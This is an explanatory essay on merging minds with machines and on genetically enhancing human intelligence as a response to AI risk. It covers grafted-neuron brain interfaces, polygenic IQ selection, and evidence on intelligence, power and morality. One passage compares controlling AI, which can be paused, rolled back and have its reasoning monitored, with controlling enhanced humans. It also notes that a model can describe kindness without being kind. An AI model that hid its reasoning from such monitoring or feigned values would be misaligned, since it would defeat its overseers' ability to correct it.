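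The cells remained poor players, but most of the criticism was about the paper's title, which described them as showing "sentience". The team used the word to mean responding adaptively to sensory input. In 2023 about thirty scientists objected that most readers would take it to mean that the cells had feelings. The dispute doesn't affect the more modest finding that feedback can change what a dish of neurons does.

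In 2023 a team at Indiana University connected a brain *organoid*, a small ball of human brain tissue grown from stem cells, to a program that learned to interpret its activity. The system had to identify which of eight speakers had made a vowel sound. It was right about half the time at first and 78 per cent of the time after two days of training. When the team gave the tissue a drug that stops neurons from changing their connections, the system no longer improved, so the tissue itself had been changing during training.

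Cortical Labs began selling the CL1, a computer containing human neurons, in 2025 for about $35,000. It keeps the cells alive for up to six months, so someone who used such cells to help them think for forty years would need about eighty batches. Nobody can copy the connections from one batch to the next, so each new batch would have to learn its task from scratch.

### Neurons in a living brain

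Cells inside the body might last longer, because the brain's blood supply can feed them. In 2022, Omer Revah, Sergiu Pașca and colleagues at Stanford University transplanted human organoids into the brains of newborn rats whose immune systems couldn't reject them. Over several months, the human tissue grew to fill about a third of one hemisphere. Some of its neurons responded when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers.

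The human cells could also influence what the rats did. The team had altered some of them to fire in response to blue light, and gave the rats water when the light was on. After about two weeks, the rats licked for water when blue light activated the human cells. The rats were already thirsty and had learned to treat the cells' activity as a sign that water was available, so the human tissue wasn't really controlling them. But the experiment shows that a brain can learn to use signals from grafted cells, at least if it receives the cells soon after birth.

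Companies want to use grafted neurons to connect the brain to electronics. The US patent office granted Neuralink a patent on such a device on 17 November 2026, according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). Surgeons would lay a sheet of lab-grown neurons, up to about a millimetre thick, on the surface of the cortex. Over several weeks, the cells would grow down into the brain and form synapses with its neurons.

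The machine would then exchange signals only with the sheet. To read from the brain, a camera would record grafted cells that glow when active. To write to it, a light would make the cells fire, and they would pass the signal on through their new connections. Another version uses electrodes instead of a camera and light. In both versions, nothing sharp has to enter the cortex, which could avoid much of the damage caused by electrodes inserted there.

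Neuralink tested grafted cells in adult mice. Eleven mice learned to raise or lower a tone by changing the activity of selected grafted cells, and as a group they did better than chance by the third day. Sending signals into the brain through the graft was harder. Only three of seven mice learned to respond reliably when light activated the graft, and they took an average of 21 days. According to the patent, this was because few of the cells had taken up the gene that makes them sensitive to light.

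Science Corporation, founded by two of the patent's inventors, is working on a similar device. Its researchers placed about 90,000 mouse neurons in tiny wells on a piece of glass and laid the glass on the brain. Five of nine mice learned to report when light activated the cells. About half the wells still contained neurons after three weeks. Inside BCI reports that the company hopes to test a device in a person within 16 months. Neuralink's plans for the patent aren't public.

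These grafts are better thought of as connections to the brain than as extra brainpower. Adding 90,000 neurons to the 16 billion in a human cortex would increase their number by less than a thousandth of 1 per cent. A graft large enough to do much thinking would be no more part of the original brain than a computer is. The original brain could therefore be a tiny share of a merged mind, even if that mind consisted entirely of living human neurons.

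### When hardware, software and wetware all change

A device like the one in the patent combines electronics, programs and neurons, which change in different ways. The electronics wear out over years, while the device's maker can replace a program overnight. Neurons form and lose connections throughout life, partly in response to the electronics and programs. For example, the mice that learned to control a tone adapted to a program in three days.

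This adaptation can hide a fault. Suppose an implant moves a cursor according to a simple rule:

cursor speed = spikes fired per second × share of spikes detected × the program's multiplier

The user wants a speed of 200 pixels per second. The table shows what happens as the electrode gets worse and the maker updates the program to compensate.

| Time | Spikes fired per second | Share detected | Multiplier | Cursor speed |
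|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 40 | 50% | 10 | 200 |
| Six months later | 80 | 25% | 10 | 200 |
| Morning after the update | 80 | 25% | 20 | 400 |
| A month after the update | 40 | 25% | 20 | 200 |
| Maker restores the old program | 40 | 25% | 10 | 100 |

In the first six months, the electrode loses half its sensitivity, but the user's brain learns to fire twice as often, so the cursor works as well as before. The maker notices the weak signal and doubles the multiplier to compensate. Because the brain has already compensated, the cursor now moves twice as fast as the user wants.

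If the maker restores the old program that morning, everything works again. A month later, the old program makes the cursor too slow because the brain has adapted to the new one, and even a perfect backup of the software can't return the brain to its earlier state.

With a cursor, this is only a nuisance, because the user can see it overshoot and a few minutes of calibration will fix it. But suppose the program reads how confident someone feels about a plan and passes this to the machine part of a merged mind. After the same update, the machine treats mild confidence as near certainty. The person makes several rash decisions and learns to distrust the feeling of being sure. Their brain has now adapted to the software's error, so even after the maker finds and corrects it, the person is still too hesitant, perhaps even about decisions that don't involve the machine.

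Nobody has observed this in a patient, and current implants are too simple to cause it. If it did happen, it would be hard to diagnose. Engineers usually find a fault by changing one part at a time and keeping everything else the same, but they can't hold a living brain constant. There is also no target on a screen to show how confident someone should be.

Removing the device might not help either. Grafted neurons would have grown into the brain, and the brain's own neurons would have adapted to them. The Hogan twins' doctors decided against separating them partly because a surgeon would have had to cut through too much normal tissue, and one surgeon said the operation could have been fatal. In 2003 Ladan and Laleh Bijani, Iranian twins joined at the head, chose to be separated at 29, and both died. Dominus reports that their surgeons had studied many images of their brains but were surprised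 by a major vein the sisters shared.

### What cochlear implants suggest

Supporters of merging can reply that brains have coped with this kind of change for decades. A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical pulses in the auditory nerve. Sotala and Valpola note that it generally uses only 16 to 22 electrodes, yet many users can follow everyday speech without lip-reading. Speech often sounds strange at first and becomes clearer over months as the brain learns to interpret the pulses. Specialists also adjust the settings from time to time, and users adapt.

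Brains can also compensate for serious damage, especially if it happens slowly. Sotala and Valpola cite a 2007 report on a French office worker whose skull was mostly full of fluid, with the brain tissue pressed into a thin layer around it. He was married and had two children. The patient with one remaining centimetre of corpus callosum is another example. Since brains can adapt to this much damage, a software update seems unlikely to ruin one.

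The reply is convincing about hearing and movement, where users can easily tell whether they are improving. Someone with a cochlear implant who mishears a word soon finds out, because other people correct them. A person whose sense of confidence has changed has a harder time noticing mistakes, because a plan may take years to fail and could fail for other reasons. The brain still adapts to the change, but without reliable feedback.

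A brain can also recover an ability without returning to its earlier state. The patient's hemispheres worked together again because his brain had begun using other routes, some of them unusual. The difference hardly matters for seeing, hearing or speaking, but it matters more if the aim is to keep someone's judgement and values as they were.

Makers could reduce the risk by introducing changes slowly. If the maker in the example had raised the multiplier by 1 per cent a day, doubling it would have taken about 70 days, and the user's brain could have adapted without the cursor overshooting much. But slow changes are harder to notice, so makers would need to test people's judgement regularly on problems with known answers.

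## How people with greatly expanded intelligence might behave

Someone could keep all their values through a merge and still become far more powerful than everyone around them. Nobody knows how such a person would behave, because nobody like that has ever lived. Supporters of one detailed plan want to create such people through genetic engineering instead of machines, making them intelligent enough to deal with the dangers of AI. The plan is a useful test case because these people's brains would be entirely human, so most reasons to worry about them would also apply to a merged mind.

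### Seven standard deviations above average

The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studying how to stop AI from destroying humanity. He concluded that he wasn't clever enough to solve the problem, and he doesn't think anyone else is, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* His 2024 overview of ways to increase human intelligence, posted under the name tsvibt, proposes creating many people whose abilities are seven standard deviations above average.

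On the usual IQ scale, a standard deviation is 15 points, so seven standard deviations above average is an IQ of 205. If IQ follows a bell curve, about one person in a trillion is that intelligent, and there is about a 1 in 100 chance that any such person is alive today. Benson-Tilsen chose this target because he thinks AI raises philosophical problems that the present population can't solve in the few decades available. He wouldn't go higher, because changing how people develop has risks of its own.

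His method relies on the many genetic variants that each have a tiny effect on intelligence. A *polygenic score* adds these effects up to predict a person's IQ. If a laboratory selects or edits cells to raise the score, the expected gain, in standard deviations, is:

gain in IQ = increase in the score × √(share of IQ variation that the score explains)

Existing genetic scores explain about 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, which Benson-Tilsen rounds down to one-ninth. He thinks a laboratory could raise the score by ten standard deviations. Multiplying ten by the square root of one-ninth gives a gain of 3.3 standard deviations of IQ, or about 50 points. To gain seven standard deviations of IQ, the score would have to explain about 49 per cent of the variation. The calculation assumes that the effects of genetic variants keep adding up in combinations nobody has ever been born with.

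### Why supporters trust people more than machines

Yudkowsky and Soares also support enhancing people, although they liken trying to keep up with AI this way to building a cyborg horse in 1908 to race the Model T. They want many researchers "one or two steps" beyond Einstein to have many years or even decades to work out how to build a safe superintelligence. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, compares today's AI researchers to alchemists, who sincerely thought they were close to making gold. Smarter researchers might notice when they were fooling themselves, and stop expecting an idea to work when it wouldn't.

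They expect such people to be safer than a new machine mind because humans come "pre-aligned". An enhanced person would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else. If Anyone Builds It's *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* adds that people can usually follow each other's reasoning, and have some chance of telling who is kind and who is "somewhat sociopathic". An enhanced person would presumably also have had a childhood, with parents and friends whose good opinion mattered to them.

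Yudkowsky and Soares worry that people with greatly expanded intelligence might seize power. They think the risk is manageable if these people are visibly altruistic to begin with, become more intelligent only slowly, and work in a well-designed institution.

The first condition is hard to combine with Benson-Tilsen's method, because nobody can tell whether an embryo will be altruistic. An institution could choose the kindest of the enhanced children once they had grown up, but the others would be just as intelligent and would still be part of society. With an implant, an institution could choose a fifty-year-old with a long record of decency, but the device might then change her character.

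### Why Benson-Tilsen prefers genes

Benson-Tilsen expects the most value drift from uploading, which he calls emulation. The structures beneath the cortex, which shape much of what people want, are more varied than the cortex, so scientists would find them harder to model. Where they didn't understand a detail, they would use trial and error until the simulation worked. The simulation could then think very well but have motives that came partly from this trial and error instead of from a human childhood.

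A partly successful brain emulation could also help AI developers make a major advance. An emulated mind could keep growing because it wouldn't have to fit inside a skull. Genetic engineering, by contrast, starts with a normal brain and changes it gradually.

His objection to brain-computer interfaces is different. He thinks implants with so few connections probably won't make people much better at solving problems. He is more hopeful about linking brain tissue to other brain tissue, since neurons can already organise themselves.

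Any of these methods could damage the brain. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that human brains did not evolve to be easy to modify, so even uploads that could edit themselves freely might struggle to find changes that improved them much. Benson-Tilsen discusses a similar idea called Algernon's law, which holds that if evolution could easily have made people more intelligent but didn't, the change probably has a drawback. For example, a brain that used more energy would have been dangerous during a famine.

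There are ways around this law. Food is no longer scarce for most people, and natural selection removes harmful mutations only slowly. Genetic selection would also mostly use variants that healthy people already carry. That is reassuring about each variant, but much less so about thousands combined. If a combination caused mania or indifference to other people, doctors might not discover it until the first children were teenagers.

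Yudkowsky was cautious about enhancing human intelligence long before his book with Soares. He wrote in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that enhancement would help with building a friendly AI but was "not necessarily safer, or easier" than building one.

The genetic route is also slow. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (Beren, 2025) estimates that the technology needs 15 to 30 years and the children at least 20 more, which would put the benefits 40 to 50 years away. Benson-Tilsen admits in *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* that this is a very common objection. He, Yudkowsky and Soares want people to halt or slow AI development first.

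### More power to do harm

In their 2008 article *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu gave the best-known argument against enhancing only intelligence. A small minority of people would like to cause enormous harm, but most of them can't, because making a biological weapon, for instance, takes rare skill. If enhancement made that skill common, or sped up the science that makes weapons easier to build, more of these people would succeed.

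The argument holds even if enhanced people are no worse than others. Suppose that one person in a million would cause a global catastrophe if they could, and that anyone able and willing succeeds.

| People able to cause a catastrophe | Chance that at least one is willing |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | Over 99.99% |

If 10 million people were able to cause a catastrophe, keeping the chance of one at 1 per cent would require that no more than about one person in a billion be willing to cause it. Enhancement would therefore have to make people a thousand times less likely to want a catastrophe, and a modest improvement in the average person's character would hardly help.

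Benson-Tilsen replies in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that if everyone has access to human intelligence amplification (HIA), the decent majority also becomes better at stopping the few who mean harm. He also argues that good outcomes need more intelligence than bad ones, just as healing a patient through surgery takes more skill than cutting one open. Extra intelligence should therefore help people who want to do good more than people who want to do harm.

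That reply works if defenders can act in time. In a 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky gives reasons to doubt this. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, and there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion. He jokes that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by a point every year and a half. By that rule, adding 50 points to everyone's IQ would be as dangerous as 75 years of technological progress. But the danger would also keep growing without enhancement, which counts against simply refusing it.

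### Whether enhanced people would be harder to control than AI

Beren thinks enhanced humans would be harder to align than AI. People are known to want power and status, and some lie and plot. Developers can copy an AI, pause it, restore an earlier version, monitor much of its reasoning and control what it learns from, but none of this is possible with a person. An experiment on how genes affect character would take twenty years, and if one child in ten turned out to be a brilliant sociopath, there would be no decent way to undo it.

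Beren also argues that most of the values people want an AI to have come from culture and language, which language models can learn, rather than from anything special in human brains. This is a good objection to the word "pre-aligned". But a model can describe kindness accurately without being kind, as sociopaths often do. Most people also become reasonably decent without anyone reading their thoughts or restoring an earlier version of them. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on that decency as a starting point, while Beren compares how well each kind of mind could be corrected.

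Merging a human mind with a machine could lose an advantage of each. The machine part might not share human motives, and its developers couldn't restore the brain to an earlier state.

Beren counts human variety as a disadvantage because each enhanced person would have to turn out well separately. Variety is also a protection, because one cruel person would face thousands of equally clever people, whereas a flaw in an AI model is present in every copy. The protection would work only if the others disagreed with one another often enough to notice him or her.

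### Benson-Tilsen's own list of dangers

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen later listed every reason he could think of why his programme might make things worse. He doesn't believe all of them, but writes that some give him "real pause".

His most specific worry is that extra intelligence would speed up dangerous AI research more than safety research. People trying to make AI more capable can run many experiments at once and see quickly what works. Alignment researchers can't yet test their ideas on the systems they are most worried about, so they depend more on patience and on finding flaws in their own reasoning. Regulation would speed up least, because persuading the public and negotiating treaties take time even for very intelligent people.

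The first users might also be unusually reckless. If most people thought enhancement was wrong, the parents who chose it for their children anyway would tend to be people who ignore rules, and they might pass that attitude on. The children could face persecution and become hostile. Other people would find it hard to tell when these children were lying or mistaken. If the children formed a close community, they might share blind spots and persuade everyone else to trust them.

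Another danger is that people would become more capable without becoming wiser. Benson-Tilsen imagines a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength. If the child also had an adult's self-control, it might do little damage, but strength alone would be disastrous. Laboratories can raise IQ partly because it is easy to measure, and there is no comparable test of wisdom.

Benson-Tilsen answered in the first essay that wisdom and judgement are difficult cognitive tasks too, so more intelligent people should be better at them. They might also see sooner that the AI they were building was dangerous. A commenter on the second essay disagreed. He supposed that his own IQ was 145, estimated that millions of people have a higher one, and pointed out that almost none of them work on the risks of AI. Most have other interests, so this is only weak evidence about their judgement. Still, it suggests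 that intelligence alone doesn't lead people to the problem Benson-Tilsen wants them to solve. Benson-Tilsen replied that enhancement would probably still be very valuable, but that influencing other traits, for example through good parenting, would also be important.

In *New cause area*, posted in March 2026, he still thinks that enhancement reduces the risk from AI, but isn't sure.

### What is known about intelligence and conduct

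Within the normal range, more intelligent people behave slightly better on average. Some of the evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. In 2008 the economist Garett Jones compared decades of experiments at American universities. Students cooperated about 5 to 8 percentage points more often for each additional 100 points in their university's average SAT score.

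Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos later sorted volunteers into groups by intelligence and had them play repeated games. Cooperation began at similar rates in both kinds of group, then rose to a very high level in the more intelligent groups and fell in the others. But when the researchers made each game likely to end sooner, so that there was less to gain from keeping a partner's trust, the difference disappeared.

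This result matters most for predicting how enhanced people would behave. The more intelligent players seem to have cooperated because they understood that it benefited them. Someone with an IQ of 205 would have good reason to cooperate with others like them, but might have much less reason to cooperate with ordinary people, who could neither help them much nor punish them.

In a 2012 study of about 700,000 Swedish men, Thomas Frisell and colleagues found that those who scored higher on the military's intelligence test were less likely to have been convicted of a violent crime. The association was only about half as strong between full brothers, so much of it probably comes from family background. Intelligent offenders may also be better at avoiding conviction.

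Intelligence appears to be almost unrelated to whether someone has a manipulative personality. In 2013, Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues pooled 48 samples to test what they called the "evil genius" hypothesis, and found that intelligence had correlations close to zero with narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Enhancement would therefore probably leave the proportion of people with these traits about the same while making each of them more capable.

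There is little evidence about how the most intelligent people behave. The criminologist James Oleson surveyed 465 people with an average IQ of about 149, and they admitted to more crimes than a comparison group with an average of about 115. Most of them belonged to a high-IQ society, and people who join one and answer questions about their crimes may not be typical of people with such high IQs. Still, the result shows that the benefits of intelligence may not continue indefinitely as intelligence rises.

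Extending the trends to seven standard deviations gives absurd results. That distance is roughly 1,400 SAT points, which by Jones's figures would raise cooperation by 70 to 112 percentage points, although the rate can't exceed 100 per cent. The trend must level off somewhere, but nobody knows where, or whether it later reverses. Even if it continued a long way, halving the rate of violence would fall far short of the thousandfold improvement that Persson and Savulescu's argument requires.

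### What power does to people

Beren asserts that power corrupts but gives no data, and the evidence is mixed. In some well-known experiments, people only had to remember a time when they had power. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported that remembering this made people worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view, but when about twenty laboratories repeated one of the experiments, they found almost no effect.

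Experiments that give people real control over money are more convincing. In 2015 Samuel Bendahan, John Antonakis and colleagues let volunteers divide money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could take more for themselves by reducing the total for the group, and those with more followers or more ways to divide the money did so more often. Honest people behaved better at first, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power over time. This is discouraging for a plan that begins by choosing visibly altruistic people.

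Accountability seems to make people in power less likely to abuse it. Using audits of Brazilian towns, the economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found that mayors who could stand for re-election stole 27 per cent less than mayors who couldn't. But these mayors had ordinary human intelligence, and the auditors could understand their accounts. A mayor far more intelligent than any auditor might be able to steal the town's money and hide the theft in the accounts.

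The number of enhanced people matters. Yudkowsky and Soares want a large number of researchers, but they also write of a "crack team". A small team would be easier to choose and supervise. By a common estimate, about one adult in a hundred is a psychopath, so a team of 100 people chosen at random would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. If screening caught nine out of ten psychopaths, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent. But the team would have no equals outside it, so only its own members could check its work.

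Benson-Tilsen wants many people to be enhanced, partly to avoid this, and he assumes that everyone would have access. That would prevent a small group from dominating the rest, but it would bring back Persson and Savulescu's problem. Access might also stay unequal for decades. At Beren's rough estimate of $100,000 per enhanced child, a trillion dollars a year would pay for 10 million children, less than a tenth of those born worldwide each year. Adults couldn't benefit, and everyone now alive would grow old under people who understood the world much better than they did.

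### Improving morals as well

Persson and Savulescu concluded that people urgently need *moral enhancement*, the use of drugs, genes or other technology to make them more altruistic and fair. They thought it should come before or alongside any large increase in intelligence.

Nobody knows how to make people more moral as they become more intelligent. The hormone oxytocin once looked promising. In a 2005 experiment by Michael Kosfeld and colleagues, 45 per cent of volunteers who inhaled it trusted a stranger with all their money, compared with 21 per cent of those who inhaled a placebo. The main comparison included only 58 people, and when Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the experiment with 677 people in 2020, they found no overall effect. Other researchers have found that oxytocin makes people favour their own group, which would be a bad trait in someone with power over everybody.

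Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that society still has no dependable way to instil chosen values in people, despite a long history of trying. They cite research suggesting that therapy can make psychopaths more dangerous by improving the social skills they use to manipulate others, although another researcher they mention is more optimistic.

Fenton argues in *The perils of failing to enhance* that this ignorance counts against Persson and Savulescu's position. If moral enhancement depends on scientific progress, and more intelligent scientists would make that progress faster, then holding back intelligence also delays moral enhancement. Gordon and Ragonese make a similar point in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, extending the philosopher John Harris's objection that waiting would delay life-saving discoveries. This is a fair criticism of a complete ban, but a less persuasive reason to create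 people with an IQ of 205, because ordinary scientists can also study what makes people kind, and their mistakes would be easier to survive.

Even if a treatment could make people more moral, somebody would have to decide what counted as moral. A government might define it as obedience, and a company as loyalty to the firm. Honest people would also disagree. More compassion might make someone a better nurse but a worse judge, and a more trusting person would be a poor choice to check whether an AI was lying.

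In *Better living through chemistry*, Sparrow argues that whoever ran a programme to enhance people would hold power over them. He considers the "God machine", a device imagined by Savulescu and Persson that would step in only when someone chose to do wrong. Sparrow thinks people would be unfree under it even if they never had a wicked thought, because they would be at the mercy of whoever controlled it. He expects any technology for shaping people's behaviour to do more harm than good in practice.

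Adults could instead choose such a treatment for themselves, which would avoid much of Sparrow's objection. But the people most willing to become kinder are probably kind already, and those in Persson and Savulescu's dangerous minority would have no reason to volunteer. A government could require the treatment before enhancement, as it requires a test before driving. It would then have to specify which motives a very powerful person should have, and alignment researchers have yet to answer much the same question about AI.
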